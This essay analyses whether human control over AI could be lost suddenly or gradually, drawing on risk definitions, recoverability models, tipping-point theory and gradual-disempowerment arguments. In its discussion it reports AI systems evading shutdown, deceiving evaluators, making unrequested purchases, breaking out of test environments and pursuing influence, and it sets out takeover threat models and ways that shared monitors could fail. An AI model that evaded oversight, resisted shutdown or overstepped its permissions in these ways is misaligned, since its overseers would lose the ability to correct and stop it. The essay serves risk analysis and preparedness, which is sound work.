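# Could human control over AI be lost in a single sudden event?

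## What control of an AI system is, and what losing it means

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain, correct or stop an AI system. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, three founding figures of computing, all raised this worry before today's AI systems existed. The extreme case is an AI takeover, in which AI systems decide what happens and no human institution can overrule them. Specialists disagree about how likely any of this is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with over 100 expert contributors, reports that some think the severe outcomes are implausible, while others think even human extinction is plausible.

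People who warn about advanced AI often describe humans losing control of it in a single event that they cannot undo. Others describe a gradual loss over years. Both accounts rest on the same few ideas about what an AI system is and who can do what to it.

### How people build and run an AI system

The systems in question are general-purpose models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its neural network affect one another. The weights are kept as computer files, and anyone who has those files and enough computing power can run the model, or many copies of it at once, each with the same strengths and faults.

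Developers produce the weights in training. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general knowledge from text, images and sound. In post-training, the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others until the model behaves roughly as the developer wants. Deployment comes afterwards, when the company or its customers use the model. Development and deployment overlap, because companies use new models internally before they release them, and a test during development can already put a model on working computers.

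Unlike a chatbot, which answers when asked, an AI agent carries out tasks on its own on a user's behalf, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). An agent consists of a model and software, called scaffolding, that gives the model a memory, a web browser and other tools. One developer may run many agents at once. Around 1,200 agents traded more than 70,000 messages and files during the OpenAI tests that led to a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up*.

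An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* (Common Dreams) quotes a brief in which the UN's scientific panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up in 2025, distinguishes misalignment from making mistakes. A system that errs because it lacks knowledge will usually err less as it becomes more competent, whereas a capable system with the wrong goal becomes better at reaching it.

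Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, the developer may reward a poor stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment, feedback on models' answers made them better at convincing human evaluators but no more likely to be right. Second, the model may learn the wrong lesson from its examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody told either system to do the wrong thing, and neither case requires assuming that the system is malicious.

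### Four abilities, and who holds them

Control over such a system consists of the abilities to direct, constrain, correct and stop it. Directing it means setting its task and having it pursue that task. Constraining it means limiting what it may do and which accounts, machines and networks it can reach. Correcting it means changing its behaviour after a fault appears. Stopping it means shutting down every running copy. Several parties share these abilities unevenly.

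| | Direct | Constrain | Correct | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model, writes its standing instructions | Sets filters, tools and permissions | Retrains the model | Ends runs, withdraws access |
| Cloud provider | Hardly at all | Limits machines and network links | Hardly at all | Shuts off the computers it rents out |
| Customer | Gives the agent its task | Grants or refuses accounts and data | Changes its own instructions, reports faults | Ends its own sessions |
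| Government | Sets legal duties | Forbids uses, demands tests | Orders a fix | Orders a shutdown, where the law allows |

Correction is the most concentrated of the four. A bank that finds a fault in a rented agent can switch off its own sessions, but it then has to wait for the developer to fix the fault, because only the developer can change the model's weights. A cloud provider can cut the power without knowing what the agents on its machines are doing. Governments mostly work through these other parties. For example, Hindustan Times reports that the Reserve Bank of India's draft guidance of June 2026 calls on regulated firms to keep the ability to override, suspend or deactivate a model, including through a kill switch.

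Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall the files afterwards. Each downloader can stop their own copy, but no single party can stop them all. The developer has then given up part of its control without the model misbehaving.

Operators can also have an off switch without being able to use it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) analyses control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and lists too little reaction time among the ways it fails. An operator who does not know that an agent has left its test environment will not use the off switch either. The paper defines control more broadly than usual, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control of something they care about, such as the food supply,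 because AI systems disrupt it, even if no AI system gains control of anything. This reflects what people ultimately want from control, but it makes the term cover a lot, and most official texts use it more narrowly to mean control over the AI system itself.

### Where the official definitions draw the line

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct ...". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives a fuller version of this passage, which includes possible causes such as misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

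The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses "loss of control" for cases where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own. The definition appears in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announces the panel's September brief. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

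The two definitions are similar. Both include directing and stopping an AI system, but the Code adds correcting it and the panel adds constraining it. "Reliably" matters in both, because an operator who can stop an agent only on some days does not have control of it.

Bengio and colleagues use a much stricter definition, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" instead, and the executive summary of the 2026 edition still does. The newer wording makes clear, as the older did not, that a loss counts even if people can reverse it at extreme cost. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its framework for emergency response on this distinction between costly and impossible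 recovery. If recovery is impossible, the outcome lasts indefinitely, though it need not be extinction.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, discuss a small case that shows how far apart the definitions are. An AI system cheats to get a high score on a test. Its user has failed to direct it reliably, so a literal reader of the EU Code could call this a loss of control. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition it is not, because the user can easily regain control. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such cases, since the Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), requires a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale.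 I think their reading is probably right, though the Code's sentence on loss of control does not include these requirements.

How quickly control can be lost depends on how the loss is defined. If, within an hour, an operator lost the ability to stop its agents, then regained it a week later, that would be a fast loss of control under the EU and UN definitions. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, it would not be a loss of control unless regaining control proved extremely costly. The broader definitions are more useful here because they separate the failure from the recovery, so one can ask about each.

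### Apollo Research's three degrees

In response to the disagreement, Stix and colleagues sorted losses of control by degree. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They placed these on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes preventing further unintended actions by the AI system and halting damage already under way.

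The mildest degree is Deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. In one real case, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without asking, although its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. For example, in a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, but recovery is slow. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were Bounded, four were Strict and none was a Deviation. Stix and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for the Bounded and Strict degrees.

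The border between Deviation and Bounded loss is a sum of money, about $1.4 billion. It comes from a threshold of $1 billion that the US government used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data counts as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The chart is logarithmic. A scenario that costs *d* dollars scores

100 × log₁₀(*d*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

so that $550 trillion scores 100, the $1.4 billion border scores 62, and the cheapest scenario, at about $30 billion, scores 71.

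Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity, because the scenarios contained too little information about persistence to estimate it separately. As a result, every point on the chart falls on the diagonal. The two axes are a sensible idea, but the data cannot show a disaster that is both severe and brief, or a minor problem that nobody can get rid of. Neither axis measures how quickly control is lost, so a Strict loss that took a day would appear in the same corner as one that took decades.

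### Loss by one operator and loss by everyone

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, defines loss of control as when an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its human operator can no longer prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes, or return it to an earlier safe state (reproduced in *Signals in the Noise*, 2026). The International AI Safety Report refers to "anyone's control" rather than the operator's. If the responsible operator has failed but somebody else can still act, control has therefore been lost only under the first definition. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one party can lose it while another keeps it.

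The July 2026 incident belongs in that middle ground because it was a serious loss of control by an operator but far from a loss by everyone. Hindustan Times reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says OpenAI lost control of a big chunk of its own computing infrastructure. But the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, according to FAI's *On the Loose* (2026), and people halted the agents.

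The first becomes the second only if the other parties in the table also fail. The cloud provider cannot find the right machines or cannot shut them off, customers cannot withdraw the access they granted, and no government can issue an order that anyone can carry out. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control from a passive form, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens even though no system has evaded anyone.

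### Why it matters whether the loss is sudden

Whether people can learn from failures and correct them depends on how quickly control is lost. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, points out that people in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have learned to handle dangerous systems by reporting incidents, having independent experts examine them, and layering safeguards. She warns that these practices may not be enough for more capable agents. They work only if someone can still investigate and make changes after a failure. When a plane crashes, for example, investigators find the cause, the manufacturer alters the part, and the rest of the fleet is safer.

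If control of AI fails in steps, with some of the four abilities intact after each, developers and governments can work in the same way, and a bad safeguard leads to an accident rather than a total loss of control. If control fails everywhere at once, the safeguards have to work the first time. People would have to judge those safeguards from theory, tests, and experience with weaker systems, which may behave differently.

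A slow loss of control gives people a chance to learn, but they may not take it. Maria Ressa, co-chair of the UN panel, said in July 2026 that policymakers need evidence and that it often comes too late because AI develops so fast (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). Stix and colleagues write that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to say when control was lost. People could then have years to respond without knowing that they needed to.

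## Stating the claim so that evidence can count against it

The claim that people could suddenly lose control of AI can refer to four different events. AI capability could jump far above its trend. AI systems that had behaved well could suddenly start to behave badly. People's ability to regain control could collapse. Or people could suddenly notice a loss of control that had been under way for years. Writers often fail to distinguish these events, and so treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

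### Four meanings of "sudden"

A discontinuity is a jump in capability well above the previous trend. It need not affect human control. If a developer trained a model that was years ahead of its rivals at mathematics, but ran it on isolated computers with few permissions, the developer's staff could still direct, constrain, correct and stop it.

An AI system's behaviour can change abruptly without any jump in capability. In the extreme version, called the treacherous turn, a misaligned system cooperates while it is weak and acts against people once it expects to succeed. In a much milder case, OpenAI's agent Operator made an unrequested purchase, which was easy to contain.

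Recoverability is the chance that people would regain control if they decided to try at a given moment. It can collapse even when the AI system's capabilities and behavior stay the same. When a developer publishes a model's weights, for example, recoverability drops as soon as strangers download them.

Discovering a loss of control late is also different from losing control suddenly. A government agency might hand its decisions to AI over ten years and let its own specialists retire. If the system then failed, the agency would discover that day that nobody could do the work by hand, but it would have lost that ability gradually over the ten years.

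*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines sudden loss of control as a scenario in which an AI rapidly reaches superintelligence, an ability far beyond the human level. Because this definition requires a jump in capability, evidence that capability is growing steadily would wrongly seem to rule out sudden loss. Chin's historical example of gradual loss is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when one large order set off selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. US stock indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, temporarily wiping out almost $1 trillion. Chin classes the crash as gradual because traders had taken years to automate the market, but the collapse itself took minutes and needed neither a jump in capability nor an algorithm with new aims.

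The collapse of recoverability matters most of the four, because it determines whether people get a second chance. Capability jumps and abrupt changes in behaviour could cause such a collapse, and late notice is one reason people might fail to prevent it.

### Recoverability and response time

Let R(t) be recoverability at time *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let the response time T be the time needed to detect a problem, find its cause, decide what to do and carry it out. The loss is sudden if R falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in less than T, and gradual if the fall takes longer. The loss is lasting if R then stays low.

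AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares this to stopping a car. The stopping distance includes the distance the car travels before the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to press them. Events could speed up because AI systems act faster than the people they replace, new AI systems arrive faster, AI helps invent other technologies faster, or society changes faster as a result. But AI could also speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them, as AI Impacts acknowledges, which would shorten T too. Speed alone therefore does not determine whether a loss would be sudden. Part of T also has little to do with technology. For example, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* notes that there are no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency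 response.

The cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.1 are conventions, and they affect how mixed cases are classified. If R fell from 0.9 to 0.5 over five years and then to 0.1 in one night, the loss would count as gradual, because people would have had five years to act on the worsening odds.

T also has to mean the time a competent response needs, rather than the time people actually take. Otherwise an institution that never checked its systems would have an endless response time, and all its losses would count as sudden when the real problem was that it noticed them too late.

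Finally, R describes the situation, not an observer's uncertainty about it. A forecaster who does not know whether a collapse would come in 2028 or 2035 will draw a smooth downward curve even if the collapse would take a day, so a smooth forecast is not evidence that the loss would be gradual.

Nobody can measure R directly. People can estimate it from shutdown drills, from real incidents, and from what each safeguard depends on.

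### How smooth causes produce abrupt outcomes

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviewed sharp shifts in lakes, the climate, financial markets and the human brain, and described four ways such a shift can happen. A large shock can hit an otherwise stable system. Conditions can drift through a range in which the system is unusually sensitive. Conditions can pass a tipping point, where the system's stable state disappears. Finally, a small disturbance can push a system that is close to a tipping point into a different stable state.

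One of their models, of a harvested population such as a fish stock, shows how a stable state can disappear:

dX/dt = X(1 − X/K) − cX²/(X² + 1)

Here X is the population density, K is the largest density the environment can support (10 in the model), and *c* is the maximum harvest rate. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the levels at which the stock settles. As *c* rises from 1 to 2.5, the stock declines from about 8.9 to about 5.8. Just above *c* = 2.6, the upper level vanishes and the stock crashes to about 0.4. Cutting *c* back to 2.5 does not restore the stock, which recovers only after *c* falls below about 1.8, a delay known as hysteresis.

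Control over AI could be lost suddenly if losing some of it made it easier to lose the rest. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* describes such a feedback. Developers increasingly need AI to monitor AI, so if their oversight falls behind, they lose the tools they need to catch up. The research group included this feedback in a simulation of the AI labour that produces new AI. On its central estimate, uncooperative behaviour levelled off at about 25% of that labour, so the feedback does not guarantee a collapse of control.

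The simulated failures were smooth, with no single decisive moment, but some were fast. Among the runs that ended with more than 20% of work being uncooperative, the fastest quarter crossed that mark within about five months of when AI began contributing as much as people to building new AI. Institutions that needed a year to respond would have been too late, so a smooth decline can still outpace a response. The smoothness follows partly from the equations EleutherAI chose, and the share of uncooperative work doesn't directly measure whether people could recover control.

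Researchers have looked for signs that a tipping point is near. The main one is critical slowing down, which means that the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Scheffer and colleagues show why this leaves a trace in the data. If *y* is the system's distance from equilibrium and a random disturbance arrives at regular intervals, then

yₙ₊₁ = αyₙ + σεₙ

where ε is random noise, σ is its size, and α is the fraction of each deviation that remains one interval later. The variance of *y* is σ²/(1 − α²). Far from a tipping point, with α = 0.5, this comes to 1.3σ². Close to one, with α = 0.95, it is 10.3σ². The system swings more widely, and each state resembles the one before it more closely. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the time operators need to regain full control after small incidents. If that time grew from one incident to the next, although the incidents were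 no bigger, recoverability would probably be falling.

But these signals precede only some transitions. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) explain in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* that critical slowing down occurs when a stable state gradually disappears, but not when a random fluctuation, a single large shock or overly rapid change tips the system. The last case is especially relevant to AI. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) describes systems in which a stable state exists throughout but moves faster than the system can follow. These systems have a critical rate of change but no critical level. Similarly, even if effective safeguards existed for every level of AI capability, developers might lose control because capability rose faster than they could put the safeguards in place.

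Early warning signals have performed poorly on real data. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined phytoplankton and zooplankton in nine lakes, and only four of these 18 cases looked like true critical transitions. Most indicators did no better than chance at identifying which systems would tip. In one setting, a machine-learning tool recognised 92% of the transitions in monthly data, but correctly classified only 20% of the series that had none. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, found classes of systems that always show the warning signals although they have no critical transitions. Researchers can learn from transitions in many lakes, but there is only one climate, and advanced AI will be developed only once. A lack of statistical warning is therefore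 weak evidence against a sudden loss of control.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. They illustrate how a steady rise in capability can produce either a slow or a fast loss, and they imply no date. Let *x* be AI capability, counted in doublings of four months each, and let

R = 1/(1 + exp(k(x − x₀)))

where x₀ is the capability at which people have an even chance of regaining control, and *k* is how steeply that chance falls. R equals 0.9 when k(x − x₀) = −ln 9, and 0.1 when k(x − x₀) = ln 9. The fall therefore spans 2 ln 9/k, or about 4.39/k doublings.

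| *k* | Doublings | Duration of the fall | Sudden if T is six months? | Sudden if T is one month? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.39 | 17.6 months | No | No |
| 4 | 1.10 | 4.4 months | Yes | No |
| 40 | 0.11 | 13 days | Yes | Yes |

Capability grows at the same steady rate in every row. At *k* = 4, the same loss is sudden for institutions that need six months to respond and gradual for those that need one month. If capability doubled every two months instead of every four, each fall would take half as long.

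A *k* of 40 is extreme. At that value, a 1% rise in capability cuts the odds of regaining control by about 44%, compared with about 6% at *k* = 4. Such a steep drop is hard to believe if growing capability wears down safeguards evenly. Something would have to make many safeguards fail at almost the same level of capability.

A shared component could cause a sudden loss of control by making several safeguards fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose people have three independent ways to stop a system. Each works 70% of the time until the system becomes capable enough to defeat it, a transition that takes about two weeks. R, the chance that at least one works, is 0.97 with all three in place, 0.91 with two and 0.7 with one. If the three are defeated one doubling of capability apart, R takes about four and a half months to fall from 0.9 to 0.1. If all three instead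 rely on the same monitoring software and the system defeats that, the same fall takes about 13 days.

A single decisive ability could also make *k* large. If a system became able to keep running without the computers its operators control, cutting the power would at once go from reliable to useless. The feedback that EleutherAI describes could have a similar effect, because each failure of oversight would weaken the tools for preventing the next.

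A treacherous turn would not by itself make *k* large. If a misaligned system could already have defeated any attempt to stop it, the turn would only reveal that recoverability was low before the system acted. Recoverability may have been declining slowly for years.

### Five conditions for a sudden, lasting loss

For AI systems to take control suddenly and keep it, five things would have to be true:

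1. Capability outruns safeguards. AI systems can defeat the existing protections before developers have better ones in place.
2. The systems turn together without useful warning. If only a few turned, people could use the rest to help contain them.
3. People cannot switch them off, either because they cannot reach every running copy or because the systems prevent it.
4. The systems hold enough power to prevent reversal. In the extreme case this is a decisive strategic advantage, enough power over all rivals to dominate them completely.
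5. Institutions respond too slowly to interrupt the process while they still could.

If AI systems lacked enough power but every other condition held, the result could be a disaster that people eventually reversed. If people responded quickly but every other condition held, they would halt the process partway. The conditions also affect one another, so evidence about one is relevant to the rest. For instance, a system that people cannot switch off has more time to gain power.

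Not all of these conditions are necessary if no AI system intends to undermine human control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates adversarial loss, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, from accidental loss, which arises from how systems interact or how people depend on them. In one of its accidental scenarios, AI agents compete automatically for resources and drain energy supplies or the cash that keeps markets running before anyone can step in. The agents fail from a common cause rather than turning against people together, and none of them needs a decisive strategic advantage. Capabilities also need not be far ahead of safeguards, since ordinary trading algorithms were enough for the Flash Crash.

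Institutions still have to be too slow to respond, and people still have to be unable to switch the systems off, possibly because doing so would cause too much harm. For example, a hospital could have a working off switch for its AI system, but patients would die if anyone used it.

Stix and colleagues, in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reach a similar view by a different argument. They expect society to arrive at a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control. After that, a trigger is enough, whether misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They argue that malfunctions might still occur even if researchers solved misalignment. A vulnerability that built up over years could be triggered in a moment.

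An accident may need fewer conditions than an adversary to cause a sudden loss of control, but it is less likely to cause a lasting one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that an accidental process stops when people break the links between the systems involved, whereas an adversary adapts. It recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. An accident would cause a lasting loss only if the damage were irreversible or people could no longer manage without the systems.

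### What each hypothesis predicts

We would expect a quiet period both before a sudden loss of control without warning and if no loss were coming, so calm is not evidence for the sudden hypothesis. If someone treats calm as a sign of hidden danger and incidents as a sign of open danger, nothing could count against their claim. However, the sudden and gradual hypotheses make different predictions about how much control humans have before the loss.

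| What to observe | Sudden loss | Gradual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown drills | Succeed until shortly before the loss, then fail for many systems | Fail more often, or take longer, year by year |
| Incidents | Few, or with lessons that do not carry over to more capable systems | Many, with growing costs and time to respond to each |
| Safeguards | Many depend on the same models, suppliers or monitors | Fail one at a time, for different reasons |
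| Human skills and authority | Can be largely intact the day before | Decline for years beforehand |
| What would refute it | Independent ways of stopping the systems keep working in realistic tests, or R takes longer than T to fall | Recoverability holds steady for years as people rely more on AI, or R collapses in less than T |

Much of the evidence people cite is consistent with both gradual and sudden loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes loss of control in 2026 as a gradual erosion of human oversight. Its examples include models that deceived evaluators and changed code to avoid shutdown. The gradual hypothesis predicts such erosion, but a system would also need to deceive its evaluators to carry out a treacherous turn. These findings make some loss of control more likely, but they don't show how fast it would happen.

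Counting misbehaviour has a similar weakness. In EleutherAI's simulations, observed misbehaviour usually rose along with actual misbehaviour, but for every run that ended well, another looked almost the same and ended badly. Drills in which people try to regain control are more informative because they directly test whether control can be recovered. But a drill on today's systems may not predict how a more capable system would behave, particularly one that could recognise a drill.

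The word "could" causes a further difficulty, because no number of safe years proves that something could not happen. The claim becomes testable once it names a period and a class of systems. For example, someone might claim that by the end of 2035, recoverability for the most capable general-purpose AI systems will fall from 0.9 to 0.1 in less than the response time, and stay below 0.1 for at least a year. Showing that any one of the five conditions will not hold in that period would refute the takeover version. Refuting the accidental version would require showing that people could stop the systems in time, or do without them for long enough to recover. Refuting either version would not show that people will lose control gradually, because they may keep it.

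## Setting out the rival claim that control is lost gradually

In the strongest version of the gradual claim, companies, governments and households hand work to AI systems because the systems do it better or more cheaply. Each handover makes sense to whoever decides on it. Over the years, people give up the skills, income and authority they would need to take the work back.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

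In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is one abrupt, large-scale event, typically brought about by a superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

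Her accumulative pathway starts with several AI systems that each do local harm, for example by spreading fake news or putting people out of work. The harm spreads to whatever depends on the damaged part, and harms from different sources amplify each other. In one feedback loop, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Eventually the economy, the political system and the military can no longer correct themselves, and a shock they would once have absorbed makes them collapse. In the decisive pathway, a single system reaches everything at once and nothing counteracts it.

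Kasirzadeh illustrates this accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040, though it still ends in an abrupt event. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, people who no longer trust the news turn on each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

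An obvious objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 turned from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. This is a good reason to expect damage to spread further than it used to, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, because most of the pandemic's damage was temporary.

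### How societies could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains more fully why people might be unable to take control back. People influence large institutions partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. Institutions also have to keep people reasonably well off because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and AI could remove that need.

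Businesses serve ordinary people because those people earn and spend money. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems did most of the work, wages would largely disappear, and businesses would serve whoever had money instead. Firms that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to faster rivals. Workers and employers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, even before it could. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not be good evidence against the claim that control is lost gradually.

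States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue need taxpayers less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies could end up in the same position. It would also have fewer officials and police officers who could refuse an order.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems created, passed on and consumed much of culture, harmful ideas could spread without relying on healthy people. As an early example, Kulveit and colleagues describe Sydney, a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now adopt the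 same personality after a few lines of prompting. But developers usually modify their public models to prevent this, so in this case people noticed and corrected a harmful pattern.

Each of these changes would make the others harder to resist:

| | Why it needs people now | How losing that need affects the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | They work and spend | Companies use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion |
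| State | They pay taxes and staff its offices | A state that hands out most income gains power over its citizens |
| Culture | They create ideas and pass them on | AI systems shape what voters and consumers want |

Remedies can backfire for the same reason. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, the payments would protect people from poverty, but people would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, and it is probably their best argument, because it applies to the remedy many people would try first.

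They describe two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people are comfortable but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Either could happen even if every AI system did what its operator asked. The EU and UN definitions require that someone lose control of a particular system, and in that case this would not happen until people could no longer afford to switch the systems off.

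### From measurable targets to a breakdown

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) begins with a slow decline that resembles gradual disempowerment. Machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can teach a program to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help him decide whether he should. Similarly, a system rewarded for lower reported crime may discourage people from reporting crimes instead of preventing them.

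People would correct bad measures for a while. But the systems would become too complex for people to understand unaided, so people would have to automate the corrections too, again using something measurable. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that people currently have to understand an AI system quite well to deploy it, but that AI is likely to take over this work as well. He expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would be getting richer, and countries that slowed down would fall behind.

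The second half of the 2019 post describes a sudden breakdown, so Christiano is only partly a gradualist. A system that sought influence would score well in training, because doing its job well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. Any it did produce would at first be useful and look harmless.

Eventually society could depend so heavily on automation that it would not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, influence-seeking systems would gain more from the resulting catastrophe than from cooperating. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might cause the first failures. These would push other systems into conditions they were not trained for, causing more failures. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which leaders give orders and find that their automated institutions do not carry them out. He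 says any precise scenario is very unlikely to come true in detail.

He also points out that if people became good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one as a warning. Serious countermeasures could then seem too expensive until it was too late.

### Would people notice and resist?

States regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread through the same links. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its wealth to shape government policy and public attitudes. Many governments did eventually restrict smoking, which suggests that institutions can also correct each other. It is less clear whether people would have decades to correct a similar failure with AI.

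Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that noticing the problem would be enough to stop it. A company or country that refused to hand work to AI would disadvantage only itself, and its competitors would take its place.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this picture makes society too passive. He says that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, treats technology as the main driver of events and includes only feedback that makes things worse. He expects organised resistance, like that of the Luddites (English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812), the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the Luddites were. He also notes that the EU, China and the United States regulate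 AI differently, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

This criticism is partly right. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but her 2040 scenario includes none, and in her surveillance loop resistance only makes matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but they expect AI-run security forces to be able to stop it. But the historical examples are weak evidence that resistance would work, because Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect. His point about different countries is stronger, because a country that kept its human skills could show others that there was an alternative.

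If he is right, the path would be less smooth, but not necessarily safer. He suggests that people's expectations of advanced AI could themselves cause abrupt social change, which he calls a social singularity. Though sudden, this change could happen without people losing control of any AI system.

Kasirzadeh considers another objection, that accumulating harms are too complex to track or predict. She replies that the complexity is realistic and shows what to monitor. But a hypothesis that fits almost any combination of harms is hard to refute. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would help test it, including the share of GDP that AI produces, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. If these stayed flat for years while AI kept improving, the claim that control is lost gradually would lose much of its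 support.

### Control as a feedback loop

How control decays is easier to see in a single organisation than in a whole society. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies a method, based on Nancy Leveson's work, that engineers use in safety-critical industries. The method treats safety as keeping a system within set limits, which the system can exceed even if no part breaks.

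The basic model is a loop. A controller, here a group of people, acts on a process that contains an AI system. The actuator is whatever carries out their decisions, such as a software update or an emergency shutdown. The sensor is whatever tells them what the system is doing. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and draw the loop. They then look for actions that people might omit, take unnecessarily, take at the wrong time, or keep up for too long or too short a time. Finally, they trace each of these to its causes. The study found causes in every part of the loop:

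| Part of the loop | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The controllers' rules | They are missing, out of date or too slow; people relax them after a period without accidents, or won't switch off a system they depend on |
| The controllers' understanding | They misjudge the AI system's goals or abilities, or don't notice that conditions have changed |
| The AI system | It pursues other goals, follows only some of the intended ones, or ignores an order that would defeat their purpose |
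| Sensors and actuators | Information is false or late; updates take too long; the system rejects a genuine command |

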